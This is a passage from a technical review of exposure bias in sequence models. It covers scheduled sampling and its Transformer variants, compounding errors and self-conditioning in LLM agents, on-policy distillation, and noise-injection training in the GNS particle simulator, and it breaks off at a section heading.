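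The objection is also weaker when the model has another input that largely determines the answer. If a picture beside each two-letter sequence showed which letter was right, the model could predict the second letter from the picture, and the targets would no longer contradict one another. Parsing is close to this, since most sentences have only one correct structure. At each step, the parser was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1.1 options, compared with 7 for the caption model. In speech, the sound largely determines the answer. Captions are in between, because a photograph limits what a caption can say but leaves the wording open.

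The failures at ε = 0 are weaker evidence for the objection than they might appear. The caption scores at that setting are what one would expect from a model that chose each word without regard to the others. But the parser also failed at ε = 0, often producing invalid trees, even though the theory predicts little harm in parsing. Bengio and colleagues attribute the failures to the practical difficulty of learning the task at all when a model reads only its own output, which is nonsense early in training.

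### Training without mismatched targets

Huszár also disputed the diagnosis. Teacher forcing minimizes KL[P ‖ Q], which heavily penalizes a model for giving real text a low probability but does much less to keep it from giving nonsense some probability. A model that can't match the data exactly will therefore tend to spread its probability too widely and sometimes generate nonsense. The reverse divergence, KL[Q ‖ P], penalizes unrealistic output but is impractical to compute from a finite set of examples. Huszár proposed approximating it with adversarial training, in which a second network learns to distinguish the model's output from real data and the model learns to make its output harder to distinguish.

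Lamb and colleagues' method, Professor Forcing, applies adversarial training to the network's internal behaviour. The network runs once on true text (the teacher-forced run) and once on its own output (the free run). A second network, the discriminator, receives the internal states, and sometimes the predicted probabilities too, and learns to classify which run they came from. The first network learns to predict the true next symbol in the teacher-forced run and to make the free run indistinguishable from it to the discriminator. Training does not require a generated word to match the word at the same position in a true sentence, so the contradiction in the two-letter example does not arise. A model that matched the data perfectly would satisfy both objectives.

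Lamb and colleagues accepted Huszár's argument but thought that the gains from scheduled sampling showed a real problem with teacher forcing. Their own gains were clearest in long sequences:

- For handwriting, the true examples were 50 pen movements long, enough for a few letters, and the models then wrote for 1,000. Volunteers preferred Professor Forcing in 77 percent of 768 comparisons. It had also practised free runs of 1,000 movements during training.
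- For recordings of chanting, listeners gave an average rating of 2.20 out of 3, compared with 1.30 for teacher forcing.
- For text written letter by letter, the improvement was small, from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character, and training took three times as long.
- For text written word by word, and for speech sequences shorter than 100 steps, there was no difference.

*COMO* (2026), a paper on reading chemical diagrams, contrasts scheduled sampling, which still scores each word separately, with self-critical training, which scores the finished caption. In self-critical training, which Rennie and colleagues introduced for captions, the model writes one caption by sampling and another by always choosing the most probable word. Training then makes the sampled caption more likely if its CIDEr score is higher than the other's, and less likely if it is lower, so no word needs its own target. According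 to *COMO*, this method brought large improvements over teacher-forced captioning models.

### Adapting the method to Transformers

Scheduled sampling added no training time for Bengio and colleagues, because a recurrent network already processes a sentence one word at a time. Under teacher forcing, the Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, processes every position of a sentence at once, because all the true words are available from the start. It loses this advantage if some inputs must come from its own earlier predictions.

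Mihaylova and Martins (2019), in *Scheduled Sampling for Transformers*, avoided the problem by using two passes. In the first, the Transformer takes the true translation as input and predicts every word in parallel. The algorithm then replaces some of the true words with these predictions and feeds the mixture to the Transformer in a second pass, which is used to compute the loss. *Mixed Cross Entropy Loss for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes this method as widely adopted and notes that two passes are still faster than generating word by word.

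On German to English, the teacher-forced model had a BLEU score of 29.62. Replacing words with the most probable prediction lowered it to 20.57, while replacing them with a blend, an average of the numerical representations of several likely words, gave between 29.25 and 29.58. On Japanese to English, the blends did better than teacher forcing, scoring up to 20.87 compared with 19.46. Mihaylova and Martins also included the missing gradient, by tracing the effect of each parameter through both passes. This did worse than teacher forcing in every case, and the scores started to fall early in training. They suspected the models needed a longer period of pure teacher forcing first.

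The two-pass method predicts each replacement from the true words before it, so the second pass contains one-step errors but, unlike a real rollout, no errors that follow from earlier ones. In *Parallel Scheduled Sampling*, Duckworth, Neelakantan and colleagues (2019) repeat the process, predicting from the mixture and mixing again. They prove that if every word comes from the model and there are at least as many passes as words, the result has the same distribution as text the model generates normally.

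Duckworth and colleagues could compare the parallel method with the original word-by-word method only on a small dialogue model, because the original was too slow for anything larger. The original completed 0.13 training steps per second, compared with 47 for teacher forcing and 35 for the parallel method with one pass. Average BLEU over five runs rose from 14.11 with teacher forcing to 14.55 with one pass and half the words replaced, and ten passes also gave 14.55. The extra realism from more passes made no difference on this task, which suggests that most of the benefit came from training on isolated wrong words.

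The benefit varied across other tasks. When a model generated small images piece by piece, replacing half the inputs lowered a measure of distance from real images from 52.39 to 41.47, but replacing a tenth raised it to 64.88 and replacing all of them raised it to 98.38. In summarization, a small model improved slightly, while a larger one got worse with beam search, a decoding method that tracks several candidate texts at once. In English-to-German translation, BLEU was 28.57, compared with 28.74 for teacher forcing, and further tuning didn't help. Duckworth and colleagues suggest that translations may be too short to benefit.

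### More replacements later in the sentence

Errors accumulate as a translation gets longer, but ordinary scheduled sampling replaces the second word as often as the fiftieth. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Scheduled Sampling Based on Decoding Steps for Neural Machine Translation*, made the replacement rate depend on position. In their exponential version, the probability of keeping the true word at position t is 0.99ᵗ, which is 0.90 at the tenth word, 0.61 at the fiftieth and 0.37 at the hundredth. Their best version also depends on the stage of training. If g(t) is the schedule over positions and f(i) is an ordinary schedule that falls as training proceeds, the probability of keeping the true word is

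g(t · (1 − f(i))).

Early in training, f(i) is close to 1, so every position counts as if it were near the start, and the model reads mostly true words. The full schedule over positions takes effect later.

On English-to-German translation, the teacher-forced Transformer scored 27.90, plain scheduled sampling 28.40, the position-based schedule 28.83 and the combined schedule 28.98. Reversing the schedule, so that most replacements came at the start of the sentence, did worse than replacing half the words throughout, which suggests that the position of the errors matters as well as their number. When Liu and colleagues grouped sentences by length, the position-based schedule had a larger advantage on longer sentences.

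The contrast was sharper for summaries of news articles, which are longer than most translated sentences. Plain scheduled sampling lowered a measure of overlap with human summaries from 44.08 to 43.47, while the combined schedule raised it to 44.40. Liu and colleagues think the plain version gave the model too many true words late in the text, where its own errors would be most common. The same group's *Confidence-Aware Scheduled Sampling for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) also uses two passes but sets the replacement rate by the model's confidence in its predictions.

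Liu and colleagues found that plain scheduled sampling helped on the same translation data where Duckworth and colleagues had found no gain, raising BLEU from 28.90 to 29.62 with the larger Transformer. One difference is that Liu and colleagues used blends of likely words, as Mihaylova and Martins had, whereas Duckworth and colleagues used single sampled words. Methods that score the whole sentence, including the one by Ranzato and colleagues, did about as well in the same tests as plain scheduled sampling, which trains word by word.

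### Forgetting how to continue correct text

Korakakis and Vlachos (2021), in *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether models trained with scheduled sampling ignore the earlier words. They measured what share of each predicted word came from the source sentence and what share from the translation so far. Teacher-forced models relied less on the source as a translation grew. With scheduled sampling this decline was smaller, even when the translation so far was replaced with fluent but unrelated text. This shift toward the source is in the direction Huszár predicted. Korakakis and Vlachos consider it useful in translation, because the source sentence is always right while the model's own words may be wrong.

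They then gave the models the true translation up to each word and asked for the next one. These are the BLEU scores for a Transformer that translates German into English:

| Training | After the model's own words | After the true words |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 34.08 | 35.96 |
| Scheduled sampling | 34.65 | 29.84 |
| Scheduled sampling with a penalty for forgetting | 35.19 | 33.17 |

Scheduled sampling gained about half a point in normal use but lost six points when the earlier words were correct. The same thing happened with a recurrent network and with Vietnamese as the source language. The models had started with teacher forcing and then moved on to training on their own words. Korakakis and Vlachos describe the loss as catastrophic forgetting, in which later training overwrites what a network learned earlier.

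The result doesn't fit Huszár's extreme case, however, because a model that ignored the earlier words completely would score the same in both columns. This model's predictions get worse when the earlier words are correct, so it still uses them.

The penalty in the last row is elastic weight consolidation. It adds

λ Σⱼ Fⱼ(θⱼ − θⱼ*)²

to the loss, where θⱼ* is the value of parameter j after teacher forcing, θⱼ is its current value, Fⱼ estimates how much that parameter matters for continuing true text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Parameters that matter little can change freely, while the others stay close to their old values. This recovered more than half of the loss on true words and also improved normal translation, at the cost of extra computation to estimate Fⱼ. People who rated 100 translations from 1 to 5 for how well they conveyed the meaning gave averages of 4.23 for teacher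 forcing, 4.35 for scheduled sampling and 4.41 with the penalty.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers were still applying a form of scheduled sampling to text in late 2025. *Reason2Decide* (2025) trains a model to read a clinical note or a biomedical question, choose a label and explain it. Under teacher forcing, the model would always explain the correct label, but in use it has to explain its own choice. Training therefore gradually replaces the correct label with the model's, whereas the original method replaced individual words.

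Teacher forcing remains the usual method for training language models on text, in both initial training and later training on examples, according to *Controllable AI* (2026). *S²LMR* (2026) gives a reason to keep using it, based on training a model to find relevant passages in a long document one after another. Training on the model's own imperfect choices of earlier passages worked about as well as teacher forcing at the document length used in training, but performance fell faster as documents got longer. Using the model's choices made the training data noisier, and the exposure bias this was meant to correct turned out to be small.

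The idea has been more popular for speech, where models produce sequences of sound tokens, short codes that a decoder turns into audio. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) cites evidence that accumulated errors may do little harm in text, but finds that they lower quality considerably with sound tokens. Its model predicts several tokens for each moment, which raises the chance that at least one is wrong. *Bridging the gap between training and inference in LM-based TTS models* (2025) replaces some true tokens with ones the model predicted in an earlier pass. *GenTSE* (2025), which extracts one speaker's voice from a mixture, takes the replacement tokens from a frozen copy of the teacher-forced model, so that the inputs don't keep changing as the model learns. Scheduled sampling is also still used in physical simulation, for example in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability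 with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026).

A two-pass scheme has also returned in language models that do part of their reasoning without words. In *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained models to switch between writing text and feeding an internal vector back in as the next input. Every word a model writes comes from a fixed vocabulary and so has appeared as an input in training, but one of these vectors may be unlike any input in the training data. In the first pass, the model reads true text. In the second, its own vectors replace the words at the positions set aside for wordless reasoning, and the rest remains true text. With a 14-billion-parameter model, this stage of training raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 73.8 to 84.2 percent, close to the 83.8 percent from ordinary training on text. Some of the gain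 may have come from training the language model itself rather than from the self-produced inputs, because the previous stage had trained only the small component that makes the vectors, while this one trained both.

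## Language models: mistakes in the context and training on their own text

Most language models learn by teacher forcing, yet their reasoning on a hard mathematics problem can run to 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a far longer rollout than a caption or a translated sentence. If errors in text grew as they did in the worst of the robot simulators that Singh tested, the reasoning would fail long before the end, and according to a well-known argument, this must happen.

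### The argument from compounding errors

Let e be the chance that a model writes a wrong word at any one position, and suppose that a single wrong word spoils the whole text. A text of n words is then correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 0.01, this is 0.90 for 10 words, 0.37 for 100 and about 0.00004 for 1,000. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, made this argument in a 2023 talk, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model reads its own output, and LLM stands for large language model.

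Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. The number of steps that a model can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s)/ln(1 − e).

A model with e = 0.01 has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one with e = 0.001 has the same chance of completing 693. Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 percent therefore lets a model complete a task ten times as long with the same probability.

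In one of their tests, models had to look up a list of numbers in a dictionary and add them in a single response. GPT-5, which dates from 2025, could handle 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy. If errors were independent and never repaired, this would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 per number. As of late 2026, agents (language models that act, such as by running programs and reading the results) often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

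Such results could mean that e is tiny, but the formula also assumes that one mistake does not change the chance of the next and that the model never repairs its mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the formula only as a baseline, because real runs can do much better or much worse. The paper models a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, while a contaminated run recovers with probability r or fails with probability b. A contaminated run therefore fails before it recovers with probability b/(r + b). If recovery is nine times as likely as failure, only one error in ten leads to failure, so an error rate of 0.01 has about the same effect as a rate of 0.001 without recovery. The chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 0.37 to about 0.90.

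Agents repair some of their errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained at least one error. Agents completed the task in 60.0 percent of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0 percent where they recovered from only some, and 20.6 percent where they recovered from none. They were also better at recovering from an error if they had already recovered from one of the same type.

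Errors are not independent either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites figures showing that edits by SWE-agent, a programming agent running on GPT-4, eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time, but only 57.2 percent of the time after a failed edit. This doesn't prove that the first failure caused later ones, because some files are harder to edit. The recovery figures have the same weakness, since mistakes on an easy task are easier to repair and the task itself is easier to finish. Separating the effect of earlier errors from the difficulty of the task requires changing what the model has read while keeping the task the same.

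### Early tests on articles and translations

In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether exposure bias does serious harm in a Transformer trained on Wikipedia. They gave the model the first 20 words of an article, followed by a passage of 20 to 60 words taken from the same article or written by the model itself. The model then wrote another 20 words. If exposure bias does serious harm, these new words should be noticeably better after the real passage, and the difference should grow with the length of the passage.

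The real passage improved the scores by only about 1 percent, and the difference did not grow. Human raters, scoring from 0 to 5, gave similar results. After 60-word passages, they rated the quality of the new text 3.61 when the passage was real and 3.59 when the model had written it. They rated how well the new text fitted the passage 3.93 and 3.80, respectively.

He and colleagues then damaged the real passages. Replacing 30 percent of the words with random ones lowered the quality of the continuation by about 10 percent. Shuffling the words lowered it by 6 to 10 percent, but the text improved as the model kept writing. They call this ability self-recovery and suggest that it may prevent errors from building up.

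These tests measured whether the next words looked like good text, which is a fairly low standard for an encyclopedia article. A model that gives a general the wrong date of birth can still write a fluent next sentence. As He and colleagues also acknowledge, a model that ignored all the earlier words would pass their test.

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a model to translate medical texts from German to English, then tested it on medical texts, software manuals, laws, the Koran and film subtitles. They counted hallucinations, meaning translations that were at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. For example, the model translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it". Hallucinations made up 1 percent of its translations of medical texts and 33 percent of the others.

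Wang and Sennrich looked for the cause by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to each word of the correct translation and to each word of a random medical sentence. On the unfamiliar texts, the correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few words, and after that the two probabilities were similar. Once the model had started a stock medical sentence, little in these probabilities would bring it back to the source. On medical texts, the correct translation had a much larger advantage in the first few words, so the model was less likely to make a bad start.

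They then trained the model further on its own translations, with a method called minimum risk training. For a source sentence x with the correct translation y, it minimizes the expected loss

Σ P(ỹ|x) Δ(ỹ, y),

where ỹ is a translation that the model has sampled, P is the model's probability for it, and Δ is 1 minus its BLEU score. On the unfamiliar texts, hallucinations fell from 33 to 26 percent and BLEU rose from 11.2 to 12.0. On medical texts, BLEU barely changed, from 58.9 to 58.8.

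The new method also scores whole sentences instead of single words, so training on the model's own text may not explain all of the improvement. Most of the hallucinations also remained. The two studies are compatible. He and colleagues found little harm when a model continued the kind of text it had learned from, while Wang and Sennrich found more harm when the source was unfamiliar and the model relied on its own earlier words.

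### Putting errors into a model's history

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task with only one right answer at each step. They gave the model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a single mistake did not make every later turn count as wrong.

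All but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant error rate, that would mean about 4.5 mistakes per 100 turns, which is far more than on the first turn, so the error rate rose during the run.

The drop in accuracy could have come from the growing length of the history or from the mistakes in it. To separate these, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell somewhat even when the history had no errors, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. They call the second effect self-conditioning.

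Larger models handled long histories better, and the largest ones tested, with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct. But errors in the history tended to affect larger models more. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because larger models are better at picking up a new task from a few examples in the context. If the examples are wrong answers, a model that is good at continuing the pattern will give more wrong answers.

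With thinking mode switched on, the accuracy of Qwen3 models at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. In this mode, the models write out their reasoning before each answer, which they learned to do through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Prompting other models to reason step by step did not have this effect. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may train a model to produce the correct answer instead of the most likely continuation. It may also help that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons through each turn afresh. The thinking models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

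Deleting all but the most recent turns helped models without a thinking mode, but this is possible only when the task doesn't depend on anything older. Asking models to check their previous total before each turn had mixed results. The checks filled up the context, and models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

### Follow-up studies in 2026

The difficulty of each step matters too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested a counter that the model only had to increase by one each time. The counter stayed accurate over lengths at which the running total failed. The paper attributes this difference to the original task requiring a dictionary lookup and a two-digit addition at each turn.

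Self-conditioning is harder to measure in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed agent runs and judged that about 48 percent of the failures in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, resembled self-conditioning. They caution that judging which steps in such a run are wrong is subjective. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) instead reports an ALFWorld experiment in which inserting failed actions and their error messages into an agent's history lowered its success rate by about 6 percentage points, compared with runs whose history was unaltered. An invalid action, such as opening a drawer that doesn't exist, can leave the simulated room unchanged, so only the text the agent reads is different.

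Two other studies put wrong answers to the same question into the context. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven models answered multiple-choice science questions after wrong answers had appeared in the conversation. When the models chose wrongly, they repeated one of these answers more than 75 percent of the time. The researchers had picked the wrong answers at random, so the models were not simply making the mistakes they would have made anyway. Seeing the answers also made the models more confident, even when the answers were wrong.

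*Contextual Drag* (2026) found a similar effect in reasoning models, which qualifies the finding that thinking removes the problem. When the context contained a failed attempt at a problem, performance fell by 10 to 20 percent, although the most advanced models lost less. The effect persisted even when the prompt stated that the attempt was wrong, and the new solutions resembled the failed one. GPT-OSS-20B got steadily worse when it repeatedly tried to improve on its previous attempt.

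The results probably differ because of what the history contains. In the running-total task, a thinking model can ignore its old answers and work from the dictionary. A failed solution to the same problem contains an argument that can look convincing, and the model may reuse it.

### When a model takes its own words as evidence

A history full of wrong sums is easy to read, so unfamiliar input may not be the whole problem. The model may also be inferring, reasonably, that the writer makes mistakes. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues had already described the general problem in *Shaking the foundations* (2021), using the example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose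 without information about where the prize is, it picks each box with probability ½. It then treats its own choice like the expert's and predicts the prize with probability 1, although the correct probability is still ½.

Let θ be the position of the prize, a the box the model opens, and o finding the prize. The model computes Σ P(o|θ, a)P(θ|a), which treats its own action as evidence about θ. It should compute Σ P(o|θ, a)P(θ), because an action chosen without knowledge of θ is not evidence about θ. The problem disappears if the model can see what the expert saw. Ortega and colleagues also imagine a restaurant chatbot that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu and then takes its own statement as confirmation. They propose training on counterfactual errors, where the learner acts and is trained on what the expert would have done in the same situation. DAgger collects this kind of signal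 for robots.

### On-policy distillation

For text, the expert can be another language model. Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In the ordinary version, the student learns from text written by the teacher or by people, so it practises only on inputs that are better than its own. On-policy distillation uses text that the student writes:

1. The student reads a prompt and writes an answer.
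2. The teacher reads the prompt and the student's answer. At each position, it computes how probable every possible next word would be, given what the student has written so far.
3. The loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each position.
4. Training adjusts the student to reduce the loss, and the student writes new answers.

A common choice for the loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. At one position it is

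Σ S(v) ln[S(v)/T(v)],

where S(v) and T(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the word v, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. The training loss averages this over the positions in the student's text.

In Ranzato and colleagues' example, the model has written "I took a walk", and scheduled sampling would set "walk" as the next target. A teacher that reads the same four words would expect something else. Suppose that only three continuations are possible, with these probabilities:

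| Next word | Student | Teacher | ln(student/teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | 0.50 | 0.01 | 3.91 |
| yesterday | 0.30 | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| (full stop) | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.92 |

The divergence is 0.50 × 3.91 − 0.30 × 0.49 − 0.20 × 0.92, or about 1.63. If the student lowers the probability of "walk" to 0.10 and divides the rest equally between the other two, the divergence falls to 0.14. It reaches zero only when the two columns of probabilities are identical.

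The teacher supplies a suitable target because it responds to what the student has written. This also avoids Huszár's objection that the ideal model under scheduled sampling has the wrong probabilities. A student that matched the teacher after every possible beginning would have the lowest possible loss, whoever had written the beginning. Labels are also much easier to obtain than in robotics, since a language model can score any text, in whatever quantity is needed, and a half-trained student can't damage anything by writing nonsense.

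Like scheduled sampling, the method usually treats the student's words as fixed inputs. The student learns to avoid words to which the teacher assigns low probability, but a word gets no extra penalty for problems it causes later.

### Evidence that the student's own text helps

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, compared different mixtures of existing text and text from the student. With λ as the student's share, their loss is

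(1 − λ) × (average divergence on existing text) + λ × (average divergence on the student's text).

The teacher had about 3 billion parameters and the students had between 77 million and 800 million. Before distillation, each student had trained on ordinary examples, because the teacher's feedback is of little use until the student can write a reasonable answer.

Training only on the student's own text (λ = 1) worked best for translation and for school mathematics problems. In mathematics, accuracy generally kept improving as the student's share of the text rose above 25 percent. These comparisons change who wrote the text but keep the same teacher, so they are more direct evidence of exposure bias than the translation experiment by Wang and Sennrich. Averaged over the students, on-policy distillation produced 2.1 times as much improvement as ordinary distillation in summarization, 1.7 times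 as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in mathematics. In summarization, on-policy distillation with 5 percent of the news articles and no human summaries did better than ordinary distillation with all the articles and their summaries.

Later work applied the method to models that write long chains of reasoning. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, quotes these results from the developers of Qwen3. AIME'24 is a set of competition mathematics problems, and a GPU hour is one hour of work by one AI chip.

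| Training | AIME'24 score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the teacher's text | 55.0% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation instead | 74.4% | 1,800 |

Reinforcement learning also trains on the model's own text, so exposure bias can't explain this difference. Thinking Machines attributes it to the amount of feedback. Reinforcement learning typically scores only whether the final answer was right, while the teacher model scores every word.

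Thinking Machines then ran a similar experiment. A student model with 8 billion parameters scored 60 percent on AIME'24 after training on 400,000 answers from a stronger model. On-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts raised the score to 70 percent. The company estimates that reaching 70 percent by training on more of the stronger model's answers would have taken about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether one includes the computation used to write those answers. The estimate assumes that the earlier rate of improvement would have continued.

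By 2026, on-policy distillation had become a standard part of training reasoning models. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models that used it. The method can transfer a teacher's habits as well as its skill. In LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), a student learned to reason more briefly from a teacher that reasoned briefly, without losing performance and without any reward for correct answers.

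### Where the teacher's advice helps

Armandpour and colleagues tested whether the teacher's advice leads to correct answers. They took partly finished answers and had the student complete each one many times, trying different next words. From these completions they estimated how often each word led to a correct answer, and used that to estimate the ideal change to the student's probabilities. They then compared the ideal change with the one distillation would make, scoring their agreement from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

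Agreement was higher when the student's answer was wrong. On a set of reading questions, a student with 1.7 billion parameters had an average agreement of 0.058 on wrong answers and 0.001 on correct ones. Three other combinations of student and test showed the same pattern, though in one the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. The teacher is therefore most helpful where the student needs to recover, but even there agreement was close to zero. Much of the disagreement between teacher and student was about style, such as whether to write "four" or "4", and the usual loss does not distinguish these differences from corrections.

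The teacher can also fail to penalize an error, because it scores each word given the student's earlier text. Thinking Machines gives an example in which a student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, ignoring that ice melts. The teacher, which solves the problem correctly on its own, gives high penalties to the words that began the wrong line of reasoning. It gives no penalty to the wrong final answer, which it rates as highly probable given everything the student had already written. This resembles the mistake that Ortega and colleagues describe, because the teacher treats the student's text as if it came from a reliable writer. Distillation therefore does more to keep a student from starting a wrong line of reasoning than to help it recover at the very end.

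### What on-policy distillation costs

The teacher's abilities limit what the student can learn, but a better teacher isn't always more useful. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the method works only if the two models reason in compatible ways and the teacher can do something the student's training has not covered. Armandpour and colleagues also tested self-distillation, in which the teacher is the student itself with a correct solution added to its prompt. Summarizing the solution nearly doubled the agreement with the ideal change for a 1.7-billion-parameter student, but slightly reduced it for a 0.6-billion-parameter one. They suggest that the smaller model needed every step to follow the solution.

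A student can't easily learn a word that it would never write. Armandpour and colleagues show that the push on each word is proportional to the probability the student already gives it. If the student had given the teacher's most likely continuation in the "walk" example a probability of one in a million, a single update would hardly have changed that probability, however high the teacher's was. For this reason, Thinking Machines first trains the student on text from a stronger model, which introduces the missing words and methods.

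The student's answers can also lose variety. Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 0.4995 to each of two good words and 0.001 to a nonsense word. One student always writes the first good word. Another writes each good word a quarter of the time and the nonsense word half the time. The reverse divergence is the one defined above, and the forward divergence swaps the roles of student and teacher.

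| Student | Reverse divergence | Forward divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Only one of the good words | 0.69 | infinite |
| Both good words, but half nonsense | 2.76 | 0.69 |

The reverse divergence strongly favours the first student, whose words are all good but never vary. Agarwal and colleagues measured this trade-off on summaries, which became less varied as they moved from the forward to the reverse divergence. Quality often improved, mainly when the student's words were sampled with a lot of randomness. The best divergence depended on the task.

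Finally, the student has to generate new text throughout training, and the teacher has to process all of it. Processing is faster than generating because the teacher can take in a finished text in one pass. In the Thinking Machines experiment, the teacher accounted for about half of the computation in the on-policy stage. The earlier training on 400,000 answers took more than twice as much computation as that whole stage, not counting the computation used to produce the answers.

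### Models that can revise

After on-policy distillation, a model may continue better from a wrong word, but it still can't go back and change it. Text diffusion models, which start with noise and improve the whole text over several passes, can be built to do so. In many of them the noise consists of blanks, so the model learns to fill gaps and normally doesn't change a word once it has written it. Others replace some words of a real text with random words from the vocabulary and train the model to restore the original. Because any word might be wrong, the model has to check each one against the rest, and when generating text it can replace words from an earlier pass. Random words are only a rough substitute for the model's own mistakes, which usually fit their surroundings better and are harder to spot.

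Naparstek (2026), in *Projected Autoregression*, gives a limited form of this ability to a model that writes from left to right. The model represents words as vectors and can change the last few vectors before converting them to words. In training, Naparstek adds random noise to the true vectors, with the most noise on the newest, and gives the model the noise level of each. With 16 open positions, the model scored 0.001 on a measure of repetition, compared with 0.480 for an ordinary model that always chose the most probable word. But a simple repetition penalty also stopped the ordinary model from repeating itself, and its text then resembled human writing more closely than the new model's did, scoring 0.953 against 0.849. Most of the change in the text already appeared with a single open position, which gives the model no chance to revise.

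## A particle simulator: noisy inputs with corrected targets

*Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks* (Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin et al., 2020) describes a particle simulator trained on inputs with added random noise and targets that lead back to the true next state. Many later simulators use the same method.

Their simulator, GNS (Graph Network-based Simulators), represents water, sand or a thick, sticky material they call goop as thousands of particles in a container about one unit wide. It learns from the output of conventional physics programs, typically 1,000 runs of 300 to 2,000 steps each. One step works like this:

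1. The program links each particle to its neighbours within a fixed radius, usually 10 to 20 of them.
2. The network reads each particle's material and its last five velocities, along with the distance and direction between linked particles.
3. In ten rounds of calculation, the particles exchange information along the links, so an effect can spread beyond immediate neighbours.
4. The network predicts an acceleration for each particle.
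5. A fixed formula uses the accelerations to update the velocities and positions.

Time is measured in steps, so a velocity is the change in position since the last step. With p for position, v for velocity and a for the predicted acceleration, the update is

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + aₜ and pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + vₜ₊₁.

GNS trains on single steps only. Some other simulators train on several of their own steps, but Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues note that this takes more computation and, in their experience, may not generalize to long rollouts as well as training with noise does.

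They also argue that training on whole runs can teach a simulator the wrong thing. Suppose every run in the data shows a frictionless pendulum released from rest. The bob's velocity should be zero whenever it returns to its starting point, but an imperfect simulator would get this slightly wrong, and the errors would add up from swing to swing. Training on whole runs could reward the simulator for encoding the starting position in the last decimal places of its predictions and resetting the velocity to zero whenever the bob returns there. This would improve long rollouts, but the simulator would do worse on a pendulum that started with a push. Single-step training would not reward this behavior.

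### How the noise and the correction work

For each training example, the algorithm draws random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0003 for each particle, spatial direction and one of the five input velocities. The noise added to each velocity is the sum of its own draw and all the earlier ones. This random walk imitates the way errors accumulate in a rollout. The noise in the latest velocity has a standard deviation of 0.0003 × √5, or about 0.00067. The algorithm then shifts the positions so that the differences between consecutive positions match the noisy velocities.

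Here is an example for one particle in one direction, assuming that the position before the first of these velocities stays where it was.

| Velocity | New draw | Noise in the velocity | Shift in the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Second | −0.0003 | −0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Third | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | 0.0004 |
| Fourth | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |
| Latest | 0.0003 | 0.0007 | 0.0015 |

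Suppose that the particle's true latest velocity is 0.0100 and its true next velocity is 0.0098, so the true acceleration is −0.0002. The network reads a latest velocity of 0.0107. If the target remained −0.0002, the next velocity would be 0.0105, which is still 0.0007 too high. GNS therefore uses a corrected target:

corrected target = true acceleration − noise in the latest velocity.

In the example this is −0.0009, which takes the velocity from 0.0107 to the true value of 0.0098.

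The particle's position is still wrong by 0.0015. An acceleration of −0.0024 would bring it to the true next position, but its velocity would then be 0.0083 instead of 0.0098, so a single acceleration can't correct both position and velocity. When Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues changed the target to correct the position instead of the velocity, the simulator performed worse. This is probably because a velocity error moves the particle further off at every later step, while a position error stays about the same size if the velocity is right.

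### Effects on one-step and rollout accuracy

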